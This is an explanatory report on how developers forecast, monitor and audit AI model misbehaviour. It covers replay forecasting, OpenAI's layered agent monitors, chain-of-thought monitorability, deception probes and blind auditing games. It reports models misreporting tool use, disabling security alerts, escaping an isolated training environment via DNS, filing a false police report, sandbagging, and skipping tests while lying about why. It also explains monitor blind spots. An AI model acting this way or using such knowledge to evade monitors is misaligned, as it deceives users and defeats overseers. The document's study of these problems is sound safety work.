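The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tools. The researchers measured the error in a forecast rate as a factor, max(forecast/actual, actual/forecast), so that guessing twice the true rate counts the same as guessing half of it. They fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results from real use, although they had changed the method after the model came out. They made the forecasts for earlier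 models in retrospect.

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000, that means a forecast of 15 or about 7. A developer could have done about as well overall by assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always more common than others. The table compares the replay method with that assumption and with OpenAI's usual test, which uses real prompts chosen because they had caused misbehaviour before.

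| Kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 | Replay closer than the usual test | Replay closer than assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| Rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | 4 of 4 | 8 of 11 |
| Rate changed by less | 2 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| All | 6 of 9 | 11 of 20 |

The replay method did better where behaviour changed, which is what a developer deciding on a release most needs to know about. It also predicted the direction of large changes in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the usual test. But there were few cases, and nobody knows before release which row of the table a given behaviour will fall into.

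The largest forecasting error involved calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator and presents this to the user as a web search. Williams and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times per 100,000 replies. The true rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast, so a developer relying on the forecast would have thought the behaviour had nearly disappeared. The researchers attribute most of the error to differences between the replay software and the live service. Without those differences, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

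Calculator hacking is also the method's main success. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated audit of replayed conversations would have found it before release. It was the only new kind of misbehaviour the researchers knew of in ChatGPT traffic from the models they studied. Because they ran the audit in retrospect and the behaviour was fairly common, they describe the result as limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity.

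An accurate forecast doesn't show that the graders are reliable, because the same graders produce both the forecast and the figure it is compared with. If a grader misses half the cases in each, both numbers are half what they should be and the forecast still looks accurate. Using the same kind of audit to look for new behaviours after release has the same weakness.

### Do replayed conversations look like tests?

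Replaying conversations has an advantage over ordinary tests because the model receives a message a real person wrote. Williams and colleagues measured test awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation came from a test. They also had monitors check the original model's written reasoning for remarks about being evaluated for alignment and, as a third measure, for any reasoning about oversight.

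| | Real use | Replayed conversations | Tests for scheming | Tests for reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.80% | 1.20% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.87% | 76.03% |

The ordinary tests were recognisable as tests mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file with a standard name. Replayed conversations have no more of these cues than real ones. However, the researchers replayed GPT-5.2's own conversations, so any earlier replies came from the same model. A new model would see its predecessor's replies instead, and this comparison can't show whether it would notice that they weren't its own.

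Agents are harder to replay because a coding session may involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools. This model had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. They tested this method on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used coding agents.

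A judge model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had none of this extra information and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had tuned both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so a different judge might still tell the continuations apart. OpenAI accepts in *How we measure alignment* that it needs to check whether results from simulated tools still predict live behaviour as models improve.

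### Situations the old model never reached

Replaying old sessions can reveal misbehaviour that twenty-minute tasks cannot, such as a coding agent skipping tests after hours of failed attempts. The old session already contains the failures, and the new agent takes over from there. This works only if the old sessions include the condition that leads to the misbehaviour. OpenAI's long-running model made its unwanted submission to GitHub at a step where earlier models had given up, so a replay of their sessions might never have reached that step.

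Rare faults are also hard to forecast. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one fault in 200,000 messages and advises developers to keep using red-teaming for rarer ones. Even the rates of common faults are less stable than a single forecast implies. Williams and colleagues found that the rate for one model often varied more from week to week than from one model to the next, although changes to the models' instructions during that time may explain some of this.

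People outside the company can use a less accurate version of the method. When the researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The forecasts from public data correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, which is better than guessing but not reliable enough to settle a decision about releasing a model.

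### Following what agents do

A chatbot conversation is mostly text, while an agent also leaves a record of commands, changed files and network requests. A monitor can compare what the agent did with what the user asked for, even if the user is satisfied.

OpenAI published an account of such a monitor in March 2026. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, explains that GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed the agents' reasoning and tool use after employees' coding sessions ended and sent suspicious cases to people. Blockchain News' *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (2026) reports that in its first five months the monitor examined tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them caused by red-teaming, and none at the highest level.

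This amounts to at most about one moderate alert in 10,000 sessions. Estimating the rate of misbehaviour from this figure would require knowing the monitor's recall, which is the share of misbehaviour it catches. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI admitted it could not yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor missed in real traffic. OpenAI also said the monitor had found cases that would probably have gone unnoticed otherwise, which is good evidence that it was worth running. The absence of severe alerts was only partly reassuring, because OpenAI had not switched these monitors on in the tests where its agents attacked Hugging Face that July.

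The monitored behaviour mostly consisted of agents being too eager to get round restrictions to finish a task. OpenAI's account of how it measures alignment describes an agent whose user had told it not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include notifications from the monitoring system, so it disabled security alerts. A test designer would be unlikely to invent that misunderstanding, but it is easy to turn into a test once a monitor has recorded it.

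### OpenAI's four layers

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI described a much larger system. According to the Spanish-language news site Diario TI (2026) and NDTV Profit, it has four layers, which use little computing power at first and more as a case becomes more suspicious.

- Layer 0 consists of probes. OpenAI has tuned them to miss as little as possible, at the cost of many false alarms. Internal coding sessions and the training runs of its most advanced models skip this layer and go straight to the next.
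- Layer 1 is a model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, looking for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate a test. For the training runs and coding sessions that skip layer 0, it does this at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to save space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.
- Layer 2 is an investigating agent that can read the full history, find out what a test was for and run code in an isolated environment. A security investigator looks for incidents that need someone to step in, while an alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying.
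- Layer 3 compares the agent's record with evidence from outside it, including network logs and earlier incidents, before deciding whether to alert a person. OpenAI uses it for sensitive work. Elsewhere, the layer 2 security investigator can raise the alert itself.

Layers like these reduce false alarms, but every layer can also discard a real case. If R₀ is the share of real misbehaviour that layer 0 passes on, and R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the shares of what reaches each later layer that it passes on, then

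overall recall = R₀ × R₁ × R₂ × R₃

Four layers that each keep 90% of real cases would together keep only 66%, so the first layer has to be very sensitive. OpenAI also sends on a small random sample of the cases the probes don't flag.

OpenAI tests the monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and invented transcripts, but Diario TI notes that OpenAI gave no detection rates. Monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those built on two other versions, Terra and Luna. This only partly supports Sheahan's finding about more capable judges, because part of the advantage came from instructions that OpenAI had optimised for Sol.

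An alert also has to reach someone. At OpenAI, high-priority alerts usually arrive within 15 minutes, and some critical ones pause the work automatically. But only alerts from training runs of the most advanced models can wake staff at any hour. Other alerts are limited to office hours, and OpenAI has turned them off for internal coding sessions because of false alarms. It is working on a safeguard that would pause an agent if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

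### The September escape

The clearest case of the system working in real conditions came from a training run in September 2026, when a model used DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses, to get online from an environment meant to be isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the training run was still under way, so staff could investigate before it finished. OpenAI then paused this kind of training for its most advanced models while it strengthened the isolation.

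Eighteen minutes is short compared with the months that some misbehaviour goes unnoticed, but an agent can do a lot in that time. Isolation had already failed, and the monitors limited what followed. The breach was also relatively easy to recognise, because a model in an isolated environment has no legitimate reason to contact the outside world. A skipped test is harder to judge, because the agent may have had a good reason to skip it, and telling whether it did requires understanding the task.

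### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose

Diario TI (2026) also compared what the three companies had published by 30 October. Anthropic's automated monitors review records of internal use afterwards, and a separate monitor checks training data for reward hacking. Anthropic says most high-risk internal use takes place where it can be monitored, but does not give the percentage, and it reviews only 0.2% of some kinds of traffic.

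Anthropic's monitors are weaker than the models they watch. A weaker model costs less to run and may be less likely to help a scheming model hide something, but the comparisons by Sheahan and OpenAI suggest that it will miss more.

Anthropic has sometimes been slow to review what its models do. Diario TI, citing The Hacker News, reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a false report to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and that the company discovered this 72 days later, on 28 September. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal tests.

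Google DeepMind published a plan in June that treats its agents as potentially disloyal employees. It proposes judging monitoring by coverage, ability to detect misbehaviour and response time. A prototype reviewed about a million completed coding-agent tasks, and the company based a live monitor for its agent Gemini Spark on it. Most of the events the prototype flagged were misunderstandings or overeagerness, which matches OpenAI's experience. Both companies may have seen this pattern partly because such behaviour is the easiest to detect, since an overeager agent has no reason to hide what it is doing.

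Diario TI found published outside reviews of monitoring at OpenAI and Anthropic but none for Google DeepMind. OpenAI has since arranged further checks, signing agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether OpenAI's models have tried to undermine their developer during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it if they had. OpenAI may remove confidential information from the published reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

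### Conversations that staff may not read

By November, OpenAI was monitoring its most advanced models in most internal and external settings, including all internal uses with tools, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). But NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI doesn't routinely pass flagged cases from outside use to its own reviewers. The system can pause a conversation and show the user why, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security staff.

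Privacy rules also limit the other methods. Sheahan used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from other companies' software and any conversation with an attached file. Their replay of ChatGPT conversations therefore could not have revealed an assistant that corrupts figures only when someone uploads a spreadsheet.

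OpenAI is trying to narrow this gap for customers whose prompts it does not keep. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related requests while preventing OpenAI's staff from reading them. Earlier safeguards for these customers checked each request separately. When the new system detects a risk, OpenAI receives a signal that identifies the type of activity, and the customer can investigate using its own records.

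The system targets misuse by people, but the same design could report misbehaviour by a model. It would work best for types of misbehaviour that already have a name. Sheahan's judges could describe the false promises of background work because they were free to read the conversation and explain what had gone wrong. A signal chosen from a fixed list can't include that explanation. For a fault not on the list, OpenAI would depend on the customer to notice it and decide to share the details.

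## What do written reasoning and internal activations add?

An agent's actions and final message often don't show why it acted as it did. Suppose two coding agents each add a marker that skips a failing test, and each tells the user that it skipped one outdated test. One agent had checked the test against the specification and found it out of date. The other had run out of ideas and lied about the test being outdated. A monitor given only the changed files and the messages can't distinguish the two sessions.

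Someone could settle the matter by studying the test, but that takes time and some understanding of the program. One sentence from the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it wrote before changing the file, may be enough to settle it. The model's internal activations may also differ between the two sessions.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) suggests that written reasoning and internal activations matter most for detecting deliberate underperformance. OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor can recognise many highly destructive actions without access to the model's reasoning, because the actions themselves are incriminating enough. Deliberate underperformance is much harder to recognise because a model that does badly at AI safety research or on an important test acts much the same whether it couldn't do better or chose not to.

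### Why a model might write down its plans

The 2025 paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Tomek Korbak and colleagues, gives two reasons to expect revealing statements in a model's reasoning. One is that on a hard enough task, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, as a person does with long multiplication on paper. A transformer, the type of network behind most large language models, has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of steps in a row before it must produce another token. A network with 100 layers gets about 100 layers of computation for one token, but about 100,000 if it writes 1,000 tokens and builds on each of them.

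The other reason is that models often think in writing out of habit, even when they could manage without it. Habits can change from one model to the next, which is why Korbak and colleagues called this kind of monitoring a fragile opportunity. Even when a model has to reason in writing, so that the information must pass through the text, a monitor still has to understand it.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an exercise at Anthropic that suggests private notes can reveal a lot. A researcher from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worked inside the company and played the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. This result slightly overstates how well such monitoring works, since the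 researcher presumably had no reason to make the notes look innocent.

A chain of thought can be useful to a monitor even if it doesn't fully explain how the model reached its answer. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, define monitorability as whether a monitor can predict a property of interest about an agent's behaviour, here from its reasoning. The reasoning must contain the relevant information, and the monitor must be able to understand it. They give the example of a model that omits 2 × 2 = 4 from the middle of a long multiplication, which any monitor that knows the same fact can still follow. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) also separates monitorability from faithfulness, which is how accurately the reasoning explains the answer. In the case of the skipped test, the monitor needs to know whether the agent had any grounds for calling the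 test outdated, not everything that influenced the agent.

### How OpenAI scores monitorability

In OpenAI's evaluations, a model performs a task, a second model acts as the monitor and answers a question about what happened, and a grader supplies the correct answer. The tests take three forms:

- In an intervention test, the researchers change something in the model's input or surroundings, for instance by adding a hint. The monitor has to say whether the change influenced the answer.
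- In a process test, the task has only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems. The monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- In an outcome-property test, the researchers can measure some property of the result independently, such as whether the model exploited the tests in an impossible coding task. The monitor has to predict that property.

The score combines two of the measures defined earlier:

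g-mean² = recall × (1 − false positive rate)

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses the same product. A monitor that flags everything has perfect recall but scores zero, and one that flags cases at random can't average more than 0.25. Unlike precision, the score doesn't depend on how common the misbehaviour is. In the example of 1,000 coding sessions, the monitor had a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1.3%, so it would score 0.79 even though 60% of its alarms were false.

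Intervention tests need an extra step, because nobody can observe directly whether a hint influenced a particular answer. The researchers collect answers with and without the hint and calculate

TE = p₁ − p₀

where TE is the total effect, p₁ is the share of answers showing the behaviour with the hint, and p₀ is the share without it. If a hint raises the share of answers that choose option B from 20% to 60%, TE is 0.4. The hint then accounts for about two thirds of the B answers given with it, since 0.4/0.6 is 0.67. Their method of scoring takes this fraction into account.

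With only 30 answers in each group, chance can make the hint appear to have an effect when it has none, and the score then penalises the monitor for missing it. Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the answers to decide whether the hint had a clear effect and the remaining 40% to calculate the score. Using the same answers for both would favour questions on which chance had exaggerated the effect.

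This correction changed one of their own findings. On a test of deliberate underperformance, monitorability had appeared to fall late in a training run. After the correction, too few questions showed a real effect for the later scores to be meaningful, because the model had mostly stopped underperforming.

In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read the model's reasoning did substantially better than monitors limited to actions and final outputs, and they generally did better still when the model reasoned at greater length. However, the monitors were given a specific question to answer, about a hint, theorem or exploit that someone had already thought of. The scores are therefore much stronger evidence about how well monitors recognise known kinds of misbehaviour than about how well they notice new ones.

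### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

Before Astra, OpenAI described models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. In September 2026, it reported that Astra's reasoning gave monitors less evidence than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's did. A monitor that read only the reasoning scored lower on Astra than on Sol for most reasoning lengths. A monitor that saw both reasoning and actions also scored lower on Astra, but one that saw only actions scored higher.

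Most of the decline is explained by Astra's shorter chains of thought. Astra leaves them empty or nearly empty more often than Sol does, and its short ones often omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs. When Astra writes at length, much of the gap closes, including on impossible coding tasks. But users don't choose the length of the reasoning with monitoring in mind, and at medium reasoning effort Astra writes much less than Sol and scores lower on almost every test.

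A model's wording also affects how easily a monitor can spot misbehaviour. In impossible coding tasks, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol more openly described bypassing a constraint. OpenAI doesn't regard Astra's wording as necessarily deliberate, and Astra may simply be rationalising. The effect on a monitor is similar either way. If the coding agent writes that it is tidying the test files, the monitor has to work out that it is skipping the one that fails.

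Two tests showed a more serious problem, which remained even when Astra reasoned at length. In one of them, on health questions, an intervention involving a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the justification in Astra's reasoning looked independent of the intervention. A monitor could read all of the reasoning, find nothing wrong, and still be mistaken about what had changed the answer. Astra's final answers on this test nevertheless acknowledged the intervention more often than Sol's did. The answers were more informative than the reasoning here, which is a good reason to give the monitor both.

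Some rises in the score for actions alone were not improvements. In one test, the models passed on confidential figures and tried to hide that they had done so. Astra's score rose because it hid this less skilfully than Sol did.

OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also measured two abilities that could make written reasoning less useful to monitors. The first is following instructions about the reasoning itself, such as writing it entirely in lower case. A model that can control the form of its reasoning may also be able to control what the reasoning reveals. The second is solving problems without writing any reasoning. AISI expressed this as a time horizon, which is how long people take to solve the mathematics problems that a model gets right 50% of the time.

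| | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed an instruction about its reasoning, in reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed such an instruction (AISI) | Not given | 48% | 93% |
| Time horizon in mathematics without written reasoning (AISI) | Not given | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The changes are large, but AISI had little time for its tests and warned that Astra might have seen some of the mathematics problems in training. AISI did not test whether Astra could evade monitors in practice. Greater control also doesn't necessarily mean lower monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared the two across 12 models and found that their relationship depended on the kind of instruction and on the monitorability test.

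Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when OpenAI instructed it to, particularly when monitors read only its reasoning. A specialised monitor that also read its actions caught nearly every attempt to sabotage simulated versions of OpenAI's services. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra deliberately underperforming.

The company stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitors, and that Astra respects safety restrictions better than Sol overall. As part of the evidence, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That is encouraging, but a flag requires both misbehaviour and a monitor that notices it. Leaving false alarms aside,

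flags per session = rate of misbehaviour × recall

If recall fell from 80% to 40%, the number of flags would halve even if the model behaved the same. The fall in recall was probably smaller for serious misconduct, which tends to show in an agent's actions. OpenAI also has separate tests in which Astra did better. But a drop in flags is weaker evidence of good behaviour when the model has also become harder to monitor.

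OpenAI doesn't yet know why Astra gained so much control over its reasoning. Rewarding or penalising what a model writes in its chain of thought could teach it to leave things out, but OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not do this to a significant degree with Astra. It also doesn't think changes to the model's architecture caused the increase, which was correlated with Astra's ability to work without written reasoning. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi writes that the trend has continued, and quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

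### METR's more favourable finding

METR was more hopeful earlier in 2026. For its first Frontier Risk Report, it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and found that they still relied on natural-language reasoning for hard tasks. It concluded that monitoring this reasoning was likely to work.

METR had several kinds of evidence for this. Information about the models' architecture showed that none of the companies' most capable models could carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them down. METR also looked at how well models did on four benchmarks without reasoning, ran experiments on how misleading their reasoning could be, and obtained statements from the companies that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. Few outsiders have had this much access to such information. But the report covers February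 and March 2026, about six months before Astra's release.

Astra's results weaken METR's conclusion without overturning it. Mathematics that takes a human thirty minutes is a lot to do without writing anything down, but METR found that agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. Work on that scale probably still requires written reasoning. OpenAI also gave Astra secret mathematics problems to solve during ordinary coding work, each requiring between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra solved them, but a monitor with access to both its reasoning and its actions detected this every time. OpenAI takes this as evidence that Astra can't hide long reasoning inside innocent text, though the monitor was already looking for irrelevant mathematics.

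Skipping a test takes the coding agent hardly any thought. It may need thousands of words to look for the fault in the program, but none to add the marker that skips the test once it gives up. Its reasoning would then be a long and honest record of the search, followed by a change it never discusses. The argument from necessity is strongest for misbehaviour that is hard to carry out, such as a sabotage plan with many steps, and much weaker for a small lie or a habit of flattery.

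Reasoning can also become harder to read without anyone trying to hide it. AISI found that Astra's reasoning is generally understandable, but is more compressed than that of earlier models and contains more unclear phrases. People outside OpenAI may also have less information about the reasoning. AISI found that the interface customers' software uses to access Astra did not consistently provide reasoning summaries, with up to 80% missing in long simulated cyberattacks.

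### Probes

A probe uses evidence that doesn't depend on what the model chooses to write. While a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. A simple probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold:

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d; flag if s > t

Here h₁ to h_d are the activations at one layer, w₁ to w_d are the weights, and t is the threshold. This is nearly the same calculation as the cheap classifier that OpenAI uses to choose conversations for review, but with the model's own activations as the input. To train a probe for deception, a researcher

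1. collects texts in which a model is honest and texts in which it is deceptive, with labels;
2. runs the model on them and records its activations at a chosen layer;
3. adjusts the weights until the deceptive texts score higher than the honest ones;
4. sets the threshold on ordinary text, so that the probe raises no more false alarms than reviewers can handle.

The probe is cheap to run because the model has already computed the activations.

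*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, a 2025 paper by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, is the best-known test of the idea on deception. They trained probes on simple examples, such as answers a model gave after being told to be honest or deceptive, then applied them to more realistic cases in which Meta's Llama 3.3 concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety tests. The probes separated honest from deceptive responses with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With a threshold that flagged 1% of unrelated chat, their probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

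These figures are impressive for such a simple formula, and the probes had to generalise to achieve them. If 1,000 conversations in a million were deceptive, a probe with these rates would flag up to 990 of them and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 9% of the flagged conversations would be deceptive. That would be good enough for a first filter that passes cases to a more careful monitor, but Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged the performance insufficient as a robust defence against deception.

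Later tests have been less favourable. The 2025 benchmark *Liars' Bench* contains more than 70,000 lies and honest answers from four models, covering several reasons for lying and several kinds of subject. The detectors tested on it systematically missed some kinds of lie, especially where the transcript alone couldn't reveal whether the model had lied. Access to the activations should help most in those cases. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, also from 2025, found a weak but encouraging improvement when a monitor had a probe's scores as well as the text.

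*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists two weaknesses of probes that may help explain such failures. Probes need carefully chosen data for a well-defined concept, and they detect activation patterns that correlate with a behaviour but may not cause it. The review mentions image models that recognised fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Similarly, if every deceptive example in a probe's training data involves role-play, the probe may learn to detect role-play instead of deception. It would then work well in tests built the same way but miss a coding agent that lies in a plain technical summary.

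A probe for reward hacking would suit the coding agent better. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and the company built probes that use it to detect hacking as it happens. Such a signal might distinguish the agent that found an outdated test from the agent that invented an excuse. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so independent tests of its probes would be valuable. The signal also doesn't establish the title's claim that models know when they are reward hacking.

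### Known misuse and unknown misbehaviour

Probes have had their clearest practical success against misuse by people, in safeguards that Anthropic and Google DeepMind already use. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), probes cost orders of magnitude less than classifiers built from language models. These companies can specify what they want to block and generate thousands of training examples. Even so, Google DeepMind's ordinary probe missed most attacks when the prompts were long.

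The developer has no labelled examples of misbehaviour that nobody has noticed. A probe trained on deception or rule-breaking in general might still respond to a new form of it, if the model represents the new form in a similar way. It is unclear whether this happens often enough to rely on. Diario TI reports that OpenAI is still evaluating whether the probes in its monitoring system detect unknown forms of misbehaviour. For this reason, the system's next layer also reviews a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag.

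A 5% sample is a reasonable safeguard against a common blind spot. If the probes miss m cases of some new fault, the chance that at least one of them lands in the sample is

1 − 0.95ᵐ

which reaches 95% when m is 59. A fault that occurs hundreds of times would almost certainly get a second look. One that occurs only ten times would get one in about 40% of such situations. And the model that reads the sample has to recognise the fault once it sees it, which brings back the problem of reasoning that looks innocent.

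### Flagging unusual reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to detect misbehaviour without labelled examples of it. Paul Christiano, then at the Alignment Research Center, set out the idea in a 2022 post, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. The developer starts with cases in which the model behaves well and looks for an explanation of its outputs in terms of its internal workings. The detector then flags any new case in which that explanation doesn't account for the output, even if the output looks normal.

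Suppose the coding agent has completed thousands of trusted sessions in which it reported success because its repair had worked. In a new session, it reports success after disabling a test. The message is the same, but the process that produced it is different. A detector that could track that process would flag the session, even though nobody had designed it to look for disabled tests.

Researchers don't yet know how to produce such explanations for large models, so practical versions compare activations statistically. One common method records the activations h on trusted cases and calculates their average μ and their covariance Σ, which describes how much they vary and which of them vary together. It then measures how far a new case lies from the average:

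d(h) = √[ (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) ]

If a single activation averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 has a distance of 3. The detector flags cases whose distance exceeds a chosen limit. This is much cruder than Christiano's proposal, because it detects that something inside the model is different but not whether the difference had anything to do with the output.

In a 2023 paper, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Alex Mallen and colleagues tested an anomaly detector on models they had trained to make systematic mistakes whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. The detector flagged the untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.94. This shows that a detector can find a fault without labelled examples of it. But the researchers had planted the fault, tied it to a single clear condition, and knew which cases were normal. A developer looking for an unknown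 fault in a deployed agent has none of these advantages.

The larger difficulty is that most unusual cases are harmless. An agent that meets an unfamiliar programming language, a very long file or a user writing in Welsh may produce activations far from anything in the trusted set. If the detector flags 1% of a million sessions, reviewers have 10,000 to examine. For each one, they have only its distance from the trusted set, with no description of what might be wrong. If the agent wrote a chain of thought, they could look there for an explanation.

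Misbehaviour can also be normal for the model. If the coding agent skipped tests in some of the sessions that the developer took to be trustworthy, the detector will treat skipping tests as normal. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o would have posed the same problem. It flattered people in everyday conversations, so a detector that learned what was normal from those conversations would have been unlikely to flag the flattery.

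## Can an audit find a behaviour nobody knows to look for?

An audit can find a behaviour that nobody described to the auditors. How often it does so depends heavily on how the model acquired the behaviour, and almost all the known success rates are for behaviours that researchers planted. When an audit of an ordinary model finds nothing, nobody can tell whether there was anything to find. Researchers therefore test auditing methods with a blind auditing game:

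1. One team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour or objective, and often to deny it.
2. The team hands the model to auditors without telling them what it planted.
3. The auditors investigate with limited time and a fixed set of tools, then report what they think the model is hiding.
4. The first team compares the report with what it planted.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic proposed this kind of test in the 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a model a reward-hacking objective, partly by training it on documents, and then trained it to keep the objective secret. Three of four teams of human auditors found the objective.

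That result was promising, but four teams are too few to measure a success rate. With three successes in four, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 19% to 99%. More results are also hard to collect, because experts are scarce and auditors who have learned the answer can't take part again.

### Automated auditors

A language model can play the same game hundreds of times without remembering the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three agents the company had developed by July 2025.

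The first agent investigates a model by talking to it, searching its training data and using interpretability tools to make sense of its activations. In one run, the agent used such a tool and found signs that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model. The agent solved the game devised by Marks and colleagues in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early ideas, so Anthropic ran many copies and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

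If each attempt succeeded independently 13% of the time, ten attempts would include at least one success about 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75). But the auditor would still have to recognise which of the ten reports were right. The 42% may also overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic had used the same game to develop it.

The second agent held hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. It found them by producing many suspicious transcripts, which a person then had to review. Anthropic also used it on Claude 4, where it found behaviours that nobody had planted, such as a tendency for conversations to drift towards spiritual themes. The third agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher names. Its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs, but this helps only once somebody suspects the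 behaviour.

Anthropic later released Petri, an open-source auditing tool that works much like the second agent. Petri expands seed instructions, each describing something to explore, into conversations with the model under audit, so the seeds largely determine what it can find. It then scores each conversation for how concerning or bizarre the model's behaviour was.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

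Finding one planted objective is weak evidence that an audit can find others. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3, including flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another resembles the coding agent's habit. When given an impossible programming problem, the model writes the answers to the test cases directly into its code and presents this as a complete solution.

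The researchers made four versions of each model by planting the behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then training the model not to confess with either a weaker or a stronger method. An investigating agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, then made ten guesses about what the model was hiding. A run succeeded if at least one guess was correct. The table gives success rates across all 56 models, with 16 runs for each combination of model and tool set.

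| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The ability to write the start of the model's answer, have it write the user's next message, or have it continue plain text | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| The same three techniques, with a helper model supplying many varied prompts | 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| A way to push the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

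Extra tools could make the agent worse. Models pushed towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on these. When given Petri's transcripts, the agent often pursued ideas such as self-preservation and explored less on its own. Petri's standard seeds mostly concern opportunities for serious sabotage, which few of the planted behaviours resembled.

The agent could also miss a behaviour when it had good evidence. For the model that wrote test answers into its code, one tool picked out activity related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour.

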